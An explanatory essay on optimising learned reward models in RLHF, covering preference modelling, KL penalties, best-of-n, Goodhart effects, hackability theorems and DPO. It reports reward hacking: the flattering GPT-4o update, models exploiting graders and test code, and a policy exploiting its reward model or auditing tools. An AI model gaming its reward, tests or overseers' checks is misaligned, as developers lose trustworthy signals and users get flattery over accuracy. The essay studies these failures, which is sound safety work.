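# Optimising a learned reward model: the adversarial relationship between the reinforcement learning optimiser and the reward it is given

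## How a reward function is learned from people and then optimised

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Games suit this method because they already have scores. Most of what people want from a language model has no such score, since nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a fair summary. The common solution is to train a second model on human judgements to predict which answers people would prefer, and to use its predictions as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI used it to turn its GPT-3 language model into InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT.

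The method's inventors saw early that it had a weakness. The reward model is wrong about some answers, and the training algorithm raises the score whether or not the answer deserves it. In effect, the algorithm works against the reward model, though nobody designed it to do so.

The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The *reward model* is a second model that gives a response a numerical score. The *optimiser* is whatever searches for high scores. It can be a reinforcement learning algorithm together with the policy it trains, or a simpler procedure such as drawing many responses and keeping the one with the highest score.

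### Why designers learn the reward

If a designer wants a robot to scramble an egg, it is not obvious how to compute a suitable reward from the robot's sensor readings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, used this example to argue that a simple hand-written reward will often produce behaviour that scores well without doing what the designer wanted. They instead showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game in play, and asked which clip was better. In some settings, people found comparing clips easier than scoring them. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify with a hand-written reward.

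*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, November 2018) made this into a research programme for aligning AI systems in general. It split the problem into learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then training a policy by reinforcement learning to score highly on it. The programme depends on two assumptions: that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. For example, a reviewer can assess a research paper without being able to write it. If the second assumption holds, people can train systems to do things they could not do or demonstrate themselves.

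Leike and colleagues also saw it as an advantage that designers can use a more capable agent in the same set-up whenever reinforcement learning improves. But they were not sure that designers could stop agents from exploiting errors in the reward, and called this "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

### From two answers to a score

The version that became standard for language models was developed in two OpenAI papers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied much the same method to many kinds of instructions. Both began with a model that had already been trained in the ordinary way on human-written examples. This model is the starting policy.

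Take one prompt, "How long should I boil an egg?", and pretend that only two responses are possible. Response A is "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one." Response B is "That depends on how you like your eggs." The starting policy gives A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. (A real policy spreads its probability over a vast number of responses, but two are enough for the arithmetic.)

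The first step is to sample responses and ask people which they prefer. Projects rarely ask many people about the same pair, and usually spread the comparisons over many prompts. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used 33,000 prompts for this step. The contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so this kind of preference data contains a good deal of disagreement.

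The next step turns the choices into a scoring function. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In the form given by Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each item has a hidden strength p, and a judge picks item i over item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives

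P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the gap between the two scores matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 2 means 88% of judges pick A.

To build the reward model, engineers take a language model, remove the final layer that would choose the next word, and fit a layer that outputs one number. They then train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the logistic loss, averaged over all pairs:

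loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If the person chose A and the model scores A two points above B, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are level, it is 0.69. If the model scores B two points above A, it is 2.13, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. If 88 people choose A and 12 choose B, the average loss is lowest when A scores log(88/12) points above B, which is very nearly 2. The zero point is arbitrary (Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written examples averaged zero), so let B score 0 and A score 2.

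To test how well reward models predict people's choices, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labellers whose data they had trained on. The 69.6% figure is not far below the rate at which people agree with each other, so the models probably had little room to improve on responses like those in the data. Their accuracy may differ on other kinds of responses, which a policy starts to produce during training.

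### From a score to a new policy

The last step trains the policy to score well without moving too far from where it started. For a prompt x and a response y, the objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_start)

The first term is the average score of the responses that the policy π produces. The second is a penalty equal to the coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's distribution of responses has moved from the starting policy's. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy, averaged over the trained policy's responses. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural, and it is zero if the policy hasn't changed.

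Both OpenAI papers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each cycle, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy's weights to make responses that scored better than expected more likely. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training.

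PPO only approximates the best policy under this objective. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). With β = 1, response A gets a weight of 0.2 × exp(2) = 1.48 and B gets 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.8, so A's share is 1.48 / 2.28, or 65%. Other values of β give the following.

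| Policy | Probability of A | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20% | 0.40 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 40% | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| β = 1 | 65% | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| β = 0.2 | over 99.9% | 2.00 | 1.61 |

Best-of-n is a second way to optimise, and it doesn't change the policy's weights. It draws n responses from the starting policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. With n = 4, the output is B only if all four draws are B, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41, so the output is A 59% of the time. The drawback is that it generates n responses for every one that a user sees.

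Researchers measure the strength of best-of-n with the same KL divergence, and the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence between best-of-n sampling and the starting policy can be derived by ranking all possible responses by score and defining u as the share of the starting policy's probability that lies below a given response. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n × u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

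The argument relies on each single response being very improbable. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. In the egg example with n = 4, it gives 0.64 nats where the true value is 0.36, because with two possible responses the draws often repeat. A language model that writes long answers almost never gives the same answer twice, and the formula is then close as long as n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. The formula's value also grows slowly with n, from 1.8 nats for sixteen draws to only 5.9 for a thousand.

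### When the score and the goal come apart

Both methods raise the *proxy reward*, the score the reward model gives. The *true reward* is what people actually want from the response, and the proxy is meant to track it. Suppose the 88 people chose A because it sounded definite, but its times were wrong. A's proxy reward would still be 2, and with each row of the table the policy would move closer to giving a wrong answer every time.

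*Overoptimisation* is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls, a divergence that experimenters have measured. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh ones. Lambert points out in the lecture slides *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that an overoptimised policy does improve at earning the proxy reward, and the problem is what that reward measures. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, which goes back to a 1975 article on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart.

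*Reward hacking* means getting high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. It is not always easy to tell from good behaviour, because designers do want some surprises. Leike and colleagues mention move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in the program's favour. An *adversarial input* is an input found by search that makes a model give a badly wrong output. Leike and colleagues warned that an agent might start producing such inputs for its own reward model. Lambert gives a crude example in which a language model repeats rare tokens (words or word fragments) that happen to trigger some artefact of the reward model's training.

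Failures in deployed systems can be much more ordinary than that. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The reward used to train it was based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version endorsed nearly anything users told it, and OpenAI withdrew it three days after release. According to Lambert's account of OpenAI's review, the ratings had outweighed the other reward signals. The update did well in offline tests, and users in trial comparisons preferred it. Expert testers had said it felt off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery.

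### What supplies the reward in 2026

Some tasks need no reward model. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run unit tests on code. A fixed check of this sort is called a *verifiable reward*, and *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) credits reinforcement learning on such checks with much of the recent progress on tasks that allow them. But Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, observe that outside areas like maths and coding there is usually no rule for computing a reward, so the reward has to come from data. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use is open-ended, such as creative writing, advice and explanations. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) classed a similar share of their prompts, about 57%, as open-ended generation or brainstorming, though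 the two counts may use different categories.

For open-ended tasks, many developers have moved from a reward model with a single learned score to a language model that acts as a judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual form, in which a rubric breaks response quality into explicit criteria, the judge assesses each one, and the training code combines the verdicts into a number. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* says this is increasingly the default for such tasks. Developers also combine rubrics with verifiable rewards, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports a case in which the combination did better than either alone.

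According to its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has stopped using reward models that output a single score. It uses rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself judges answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek says this gives robust scores with only a small set of human annotations.

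A model judge is also a learned model, so its verdict is still a proxy reward. *Rubric Curriculum RL* describes how training on a fixed rubric leads to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the writing does not improve. Verifiable rewards avoid the errors of a learned model, but the checks can have gaps. Lambert notes that models trained at scale on verifiable tasks now exploit the graders and the code that runs the tests instead of solving the task.

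## Why a strong optimiser works against a learned reward model

A reward model can predict people's choices well on responses like those in its training data and still produce bad training results, because the optimiser searches for high-scoring responses and some high scores are mistaken. The argument that stronger optimisers make this problem worse has four premises.

1. The reward model scores some responses higher than they deserve.
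2. The optimiser gains as much from an undeserved point of proxy reward as from a deserved one.
3. A stronger optimiser reaches responses that the starting policy would rarely produce.
4. Among rare responses with very high scores, undeserved scores are over-represented.

If all four hold, then as optimisation gets stronger, a growing share of the gain in proxy reward comes from the reward model's mistakes. If the overrated responses are bad enough, the true reward eventually falls.

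Every reward model probably has errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) traces them partly to compression, because a reward model reduces human preferences, which depend on context and trade-offs, to a single number. One number can be enough to rank the responses to a particular task correctly, so compression doesn't make reward hacking inevitable. But a typical project has only tens of thousands of comparisons from which to learn how to score a practically unlimited number of possible responses.

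The training objective does not distinguish a score that an output deserves from one it gets through an error in the reward model, so the optimiser treats both the same way. The KL penalty for a change to the policy is also the same whether or not the change is an improvement.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a common pattern in which a high proxy reward tends to go with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then moves the policy towards responses that were scarce in the reward model's training data. The score for those responses depends mostly on superficial features.

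The argument depends mostly on the claim that errors are over-represented among the highest scores. A response can get an extreme score by being extremely good or by being badly overrated. If extremely good responses are rarer than badly overrated ones, most extreme scores are errors, even though errors are rare overall. Which kind is rarer depends on the task and the reward model, so nobody can settle it by argument alone.

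The argument does not require intent to deceive. Best-of-n has no goals and no knowledge of how the reward model works, but it will still pick out the reward model's worst overestimates if it draws enough responses.

### A flaw in one response out of 10,000

A small calculation shows how a nearly perfect reward model can fail. Suppose the true rewards of a policy's ordinary responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model ranks all of these responses correctly. The other responses, one in every 10,000, have a true reward of −5, but the reward model ranks them above all the ordinary ones.

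Best-of-n returns the flaw whenever at least one of the n draws is a flaw. The chance that none of them is a flaw is 0.9999^n, and in that case best-of-n returns the best of n ordinary responses. Writing m(n) for the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected true reward is

0.9999^n × m(n) + (1 − 0.9999^n) × (−5)

For n = 1,000, the chance of avoiding the flaw is 0.905 and m(n) is 3.24. The expected true reward is therefore 0.905 × 3.24 − 0.095 × 5, or about 2.5.

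For contrast, the last two columns of the table give the results for a second reward model that has no such flaw but has a little random noise. Its score is the true reward plus an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Draws (n) | m(n) | Chance of drawing the flaw | True reward, with flaw | True reward, with noise | Proxy reward, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
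| 100 | 2.51 | 1.0% | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.5% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 63.2% | −1.7 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

With the flaw, the true reward peaks at just under 2.7 with around 400 draws. Beyond about 5,500 draws, it falls below the average for a single random response. The average true reward is also a poor indicator of the problem, because it hardly changes between 100 and 1,000 draws while the chance of returning the flaw rises from 1% to almost 10%. Best-of-n multiplies the frequency of the flaw by nearly n, as long as n is small compared with 10,000.

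With noise, the true reward keeps rising and always falls short of the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case. When the true reward X and the error Z are independent and normal, and both average zero, the expected true reward of a response is its proxy reward multiplied by

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Here that is 1 / 1.25, so the true reward is always 80% of the proxy reward. A developer who expected the full proxy reward would get a fifth less, but optimising further would never reduce the true reward.

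The shape of the errors matters more than their average size. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) makes this precise for a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores.

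Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same weakness in principle. Its best policy weights responses by exp(r/β), so the size of the flaw's score matters as well as its rank. If the flaw scores 10 and ordinary responses score exactly their true reward, the best policy with β = 2 produces the flaw 1.3% of the time. With β = 1, it produces the flaw 57% of the time, and its average true reward is −2.4.

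In practice, though, a reinforcement learning algorithm may not reach that best policy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In these methods, a response influences training in proportion to its current probability, so a response the policy almost never gives has almost no influence. They proved that if a proxy differs from the true reward only on sufficiently improbable responses, training on either one gives nearly the same policy for a limited time. They also found that some errors help. For example, scoring a mediocre response too low can stop the policy from settling on it.

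This limits the rare-flaw argument, but the guarantee is weak for long training runs because the maximum starting probability it allows for the wrongly scored responses shrinks exponentially with training time. In the simplest version of the bound, each extra unit of time divides that maximum by e^10, or about 22,000. The proof also covers only a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. Rarity gives less protection if a flaw comes in degrees. For example, if the reward model overrates length, slightly longer answers are already common, and the policy can reach absurdly long ones in small steps that each raise the score.

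### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy breaks its connection to the goal.

*Regressional* Goodhart is caused by noise. Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for errors that raise the score, so the winner's true value tends to be lower than its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

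*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. This can happen because the proxy was a simplification that worked only for ordinary cases, or because extreme cases behave differently. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better at any length.

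*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy without changing whatever connected it to the goal. For example, long answers may tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long. A policy that adds words but no information then earns a higher score for answers that are no better.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with its own goals takes advantage of somebody's use of the measure. In the best-known story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding cobras.

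In the calculation above, the noisy reward model shows the regressional effect. The flaw shows the extremal effect, since the reward model is accurate on ordinary responses and badly wrong at the top of its range. Neither case is adversarial in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because best-of-n has no goals of its own. People call the optimiser an adversary of the reward model because of the errors it finds, but most of those errors are extremal in this taxonomy.

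Gao and colleagues interpreted their experiments similarly. Under the normal noise model, true reward can only rise with the proxy, so noise of that kind could not explain the fall they observed. They attributed it mainly to the extremal effect. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold for models that could.

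### Why a guaranteed safe proxy is so hard to find

The flaw example depends on numbers chosen to make a point. Several theorems address whether, in general, an imperfect proxy could still be safe to optimise.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) starts from a strict definition. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies such that switching from one to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, they are *unhackable*.

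Unhackable proxies exist in simple cases. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the robot can never increase its proxy reward by doing less valuable work. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

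When policies can randomise, a proxy reward can rank two policies in the wrong order even if it never ranks two responses in the wrong order. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and proxy rewards of 2, 0 and 0. The proxy misses the difference between the second and third responses, but it correctly ranks the first above both. A policy that always gives the second response has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. A policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time has an expected true reward of 0.2 and an expected proxy reward of 0.2, so the proxy ranks it higher even though it is worse.

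Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens for essentially every imperfect proxy. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that contains an open set, which means it includes some policy along with every small adjustment to that policy's action probabilities. On such a set, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards for what it does, so if neither condition holds, some small adjustment to a policy raises one expected reward and lowers the other.

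Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because that set also has room for small adjustments. But for a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, subject to a minor extra condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added to rule out a degenerate case.

The theorem establishes that a bad pair of policies exists, but training may never go from one to the other. In the three-response example, the proxy and true reward are a hackable pair, yet an optimiser that keeps raising the proxy ends up always giving the first response, which is also the best by true reward. Skalse and colleagues make no assumptions about the route training takes, and they acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their definition also counts a reversal however small the loss in true reward. As *A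 Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, knowing that a pair of rewards is hackable is not enough to determine whether the trained policy does well or badly.

Skalse and colleagues nonetheless recommend using reward learning to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment, because the learned reward alone isn't enough to establish that the policy is sound. This recommendation seems to me to fit the theorem, which rules out a certain kind of guarantee but leaves open how often failures occur.

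### Low average error, bad policy

Even if no imperfect proxy is safe in every respect, a sufficiently accurate one might be safe enough. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri and colleagues, 2025) examines when a reward model's low average error on the training data guarantees a policy with low *regret*. Regret measures how far the policy's true reward falls short of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1.

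The one-in-10,000 flaw shows why it might not. If the flaw's true reward is −5 and its proxy reward is 10, the reward model overrates it by 15 points. Averaged over the starting policy's responses, the error is only 0.0015 points, too small for an ordinary test to detect. But a policy that fully maximises the proxy produces the flaw in every response.

Fluri and colleagues found that if the training data gives every possible response some probability, a low enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But the required error shrinks with the probability of the rarest response, and for a language model it becomes too small to reach in practice. They also proved that, for any fixed level of error, the guarantee fails whenever some bad policy relies on behaviour that the data barely covers.

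Their example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can come in many styles, including one that replaces every space with a cat emoji. The training data will contain hardly any answers like that, so a reward model can overrate them with almost no increase in its average error. Collecting different data doesn't fully solve the problem. If there are 1,000 harmful styles, at least one of them gets no more than a thousandth of the data, and with enough styles, no distribution of training data is safe. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee safety either if the starting policy gives some bad response to each prompt a low enough probability.

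These are worst-case results. Fluri and colleagues call a data distribution unsafe if even one reward model with low error leads to a bad policy, and they do not estimate how likely training is to produce such a model. They note that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and describe their results as weak evidence that current alignment techniques aren't ready for high-stakes use. The theorems also assume that the optimiser finds the best policy for the proxy, but the result of Shang and colleagues suggests that a training run of limited length may never find a very rare style.

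### When people reward the means

More data can reduce errors on rare responses. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an error that remains even with unlimited data, because it comes from how people choose. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. A standard reward learning method can't distinguish these motives, and may treat eating vegetables as good in itself.

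The example has three states. The common state has a true reward of 0, the means has a reward of −1, and the goal has a large reward M. At each step, an agent trying to leave the common state has a small probability ε of reaching the means. It can then stay there or go on to the goal, and from the goal it returns to the common state.

Let M be 100 and ε be 1/100. A round trip takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.97 per step. This matches the formula ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) that Marklund and colleagues derive for the best policy. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the means a reward of 5. The round trip then earns 105 in proxy reward, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the means earns 5 per step. A policy that maximises the proxy therefore stays at the means forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible in this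 environment.

Marklund and colleagues proved that, for any fixed degree of mixing between means and ends, the same thing happens once M is large enough and ε small enough. They also proved that the standard method of learning from comparisons produces such a proxy if people judge short pieces of behaviour partly by where the behaviour leads. The environment is vulnerable because the agent can't return often to the goal but can return often to a promising state that gives no reward.

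An earlier experiment on Atari games showed something similar. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stopped at the top rung and stayed there, apparently because the reward model had learned to reward progress towards the key. The agent passes through the top of the ladder on its way to the key, so it can find this flaw without an exhaustive search, whereas it is unlikely to come across a rare one.

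The theorem about severe failure covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work, and say their definition of mixing is probably too restrictive to hold exactly in real settings. They also give a hypothetical example of an AI therapist that keeps a patient doing short exercises and never completes the cure. It is an open question how often language model training has the two features that cause the problem.

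### The main system and its helper

Gleave and McLean (2023) give the strongest statement of the adversarial view in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. They observe that most plans for aligning an AI system, which they call the main system, use a second system, the helper, to train or check it. In RLHF, the policy is the main system and the reward model is the helper. If the main system can exploit the helper, the plan may fail.

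They divide the risk into ability and incentive. The main system's *ability* to exploit the helper depends on its computing resources and on how much information it has, which can range from a general idea of the tests to full access to the helper's weights. Its *incentive*, meaning the direction in which training pushes, depends mostly on whether the helper's output is the training signal. The adversary may be no more than "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD", the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights. Their ratings are as follows.

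| Alignment method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit the helper | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

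In scalable oversight, AI systems help people judge work that is too difficult to judge alone, for example by having two systems debate an answer. Gleave and McLean rate it no safer than RLHF, because the overseer still supplies the training signal. These methods can stop the main system from fooling a person, but it can still find something that fools both the person and the AI assistant.

Auditing tools inspect the main system but don't train it, so training doesn't directly reward fooling them. But if a developer changes the training set-up and retrains each time a model fails an audit, the process still indirectly selects for models that pass, whether or not they are safe.

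The ratings are Gleave and McLean's subjective judgements. The high incentive rating for RLHF is the most secure, since it follows from the training objective. The ability ratings depend more on evidence, for which they rely on attacks against other kinds of systems, including one that reliably beat a superhuman Go program. They also point out that reward models can give high scores to gibberish.

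They also consider some reasons for optimism. Developers can collect fresh human judgements during training and correct the reward model when the policy starts to exploit it. This works only if people notice the problem and respond in time, a condition that Gleave and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt have discussed. Some exploits also do little harm. Gleave and McLean imagine a self-driving car whose reward model gives 1 point for arriving, 3 points for circling the block when it sees certain stickers on road signs, and −10 for crashing. The error is exploitable, but the worst result is a wasted journey. Similarly, if the flaw's true reward in the best-of-n calculation were 0 instead of −5, the average at 10,000 draws would be 1.4, well below its peak but still better than a random response.

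Imitation learning gets a lower rating because the main system is trained to match a set of human demonstrations, which gives it little incentive to seek out unusual outputs that a flawed judge would overrate. The nearest equivalent to reward hacking is overfitting, which Gleave and McLean consider relatively benign. They still assign imitation learning some risk because a system trained this way might develop goals of its own.

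Iterated distillation and amplification tries to keep this advantage while going beyond human ability. It starts with an imitation-trained model, lets the model break hard questions into parts and give them to copies of itself, and then trains a new model to match the combined answers. The model does better if it avoids questions its copies are likely to get wrong, so the pressure is to avoid errors. But the model is also well placed to trigger its own weaknesses, and one bad answer can spread through the rest of the calculation, so the method gets a high rating for ability to trigger errors.

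Plain imitation reaches only about the level of the people who gave the demonstrations, while reinforcement learning on a reward model can go further. In practice, RLHF is a compromise between the two. Developers start with a policy trained by imitation and choose how much to optimise it against the reward model.

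## Whether better reward learning also strengthens the optimiser

One objection to countering a strong optimiser with a better reward model is that it is hard to improve the reward model without also strengthening the optimiser. The advances that make reward models more accurate, such as larger pretrained models and better training methods, also make policies more capable. The reward model then makes fewer mistakes, but the optimiser gets better at finding them, so the developer may end up no safer than before.

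How serious this is depends on how fast the reward model and the optimiser each improve. In the earlier best-of-n calculation, 1,000 draws returned the one-in-10,000 flaw almost 10% of the time. If the reward model improves until only one response in 100,000 has a flaw, the figure falls to 1%. But if the optimiser also improves and draws 10,000 responses, the figure goes back to almost 10%.

### Why both sides might gain

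Reward models and policies usually start from the same kind of pretrained model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes using the same architecture for both as standard practice, often with the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) and data. A laboratory that pretrains a better language model therefore has a better starting point for both.

Reward models and policies can also share training methods. *LM as RM* first uses reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards to train a language model as a judge that reasons before it compares responses. It then uses the judge's comparisons as the reward for training a policy. An improvement in reinforcement learning could help train both the judge and the policy.

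Another reason is that judging takes knowledge. A judge has to know something about drugs to tell whether an answer about drug interactions is good, and a model with that knowledge can also write a better answer. Wang, Lin and colleagues (*WorldPM*, 2025) found some evidence that what a preference model learns is general. They trained one model on votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and another only on votes from its mathematics board. On a test of people's preferences between chatbot answers, the maths model was right 62.9% of the time and the other 62.8%.

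Finally, a reward model plus a search procedure such as best-of-n is already an optimiser. But for a given number of draws, a more accurate reward model only makes the search return better responses at the same distance from the starting policy, which is what the developer wants. It makes the search more dangerous only if it also reduces the compute that searching takes, for example by scoring unfinished responses so that the search can drop bad ones early.

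### Every reward implies a policy, and every policy implies a reward

There is also a mathematical link between the two, which comes from the formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty. To derive it, write the objective for a single prompt as

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_start(y))

where the sums run over all possible responses y. Define a candidate policy

π\*(y) = π_start(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_start(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

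Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π\*(y) / π_start(y)) + β log Z

If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, the π_start terms cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. So π\* is the only optimal policy.

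Conversely, any policy π that gives some probability to every response the starting policy can produce is the best policy for the reward function β log(π/π_start). This function omits the β log Z term in r(y), but that term would add the same amount to the score of every response to the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between those scores.

In the egg example, with β = 1, training raised the probability of response A from 0.200 to 0.649 and lowered that of response B from 0.800 to 0.351. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 1.18 for A and −0.82 for B. They differ by 2, which is also the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses.

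Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a training method on this identity. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts the policy's implied reward into the usual loss for reward models:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π_start(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_start(rejected)))

Minimising this loss trains the policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, every reward function consistent with the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to some policy in this way, up to a constant for each prompt.

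Swamy and colleagues also proved that learning a reward model and then optimising it gives the same policy as training on the preference data directly, provided that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum each time. In this idealised setting, a better reward model is equivalent to a better policy, which would strongly support the claim that the reward model and the optimiser gain together.

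### Why the identity does not mean equal gains

In practice, computing the best policy from a reward is much harder than computing the implied reward from a policy, which takes only a logarithm. Finding the best policy requires a search because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. A developer who has improved a reward model still has to do the reinforcement learning, and may not get close to the best policy.

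The identity also defines reward relative to the starting policy, so a response with a high implied reward has become more likely than it was but may still be very unlikely. Suppose the starting policy solves a hard problem once in a billion attempts. With β = 1, making every correct answer 7.4 times as likely scores each one 2 points above every wrong answer. The implied reward then perfectly separates correct answers from wrong ones on this problem, but the policy still solves it only about seven times in a billion.

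In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues proved the general result and tested it on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be very hard in general. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter language model to prefer valid routes to invalid ones. On new networks, its implied reward ranked the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than a separate reward model did. The language model never generated a valid route itself.

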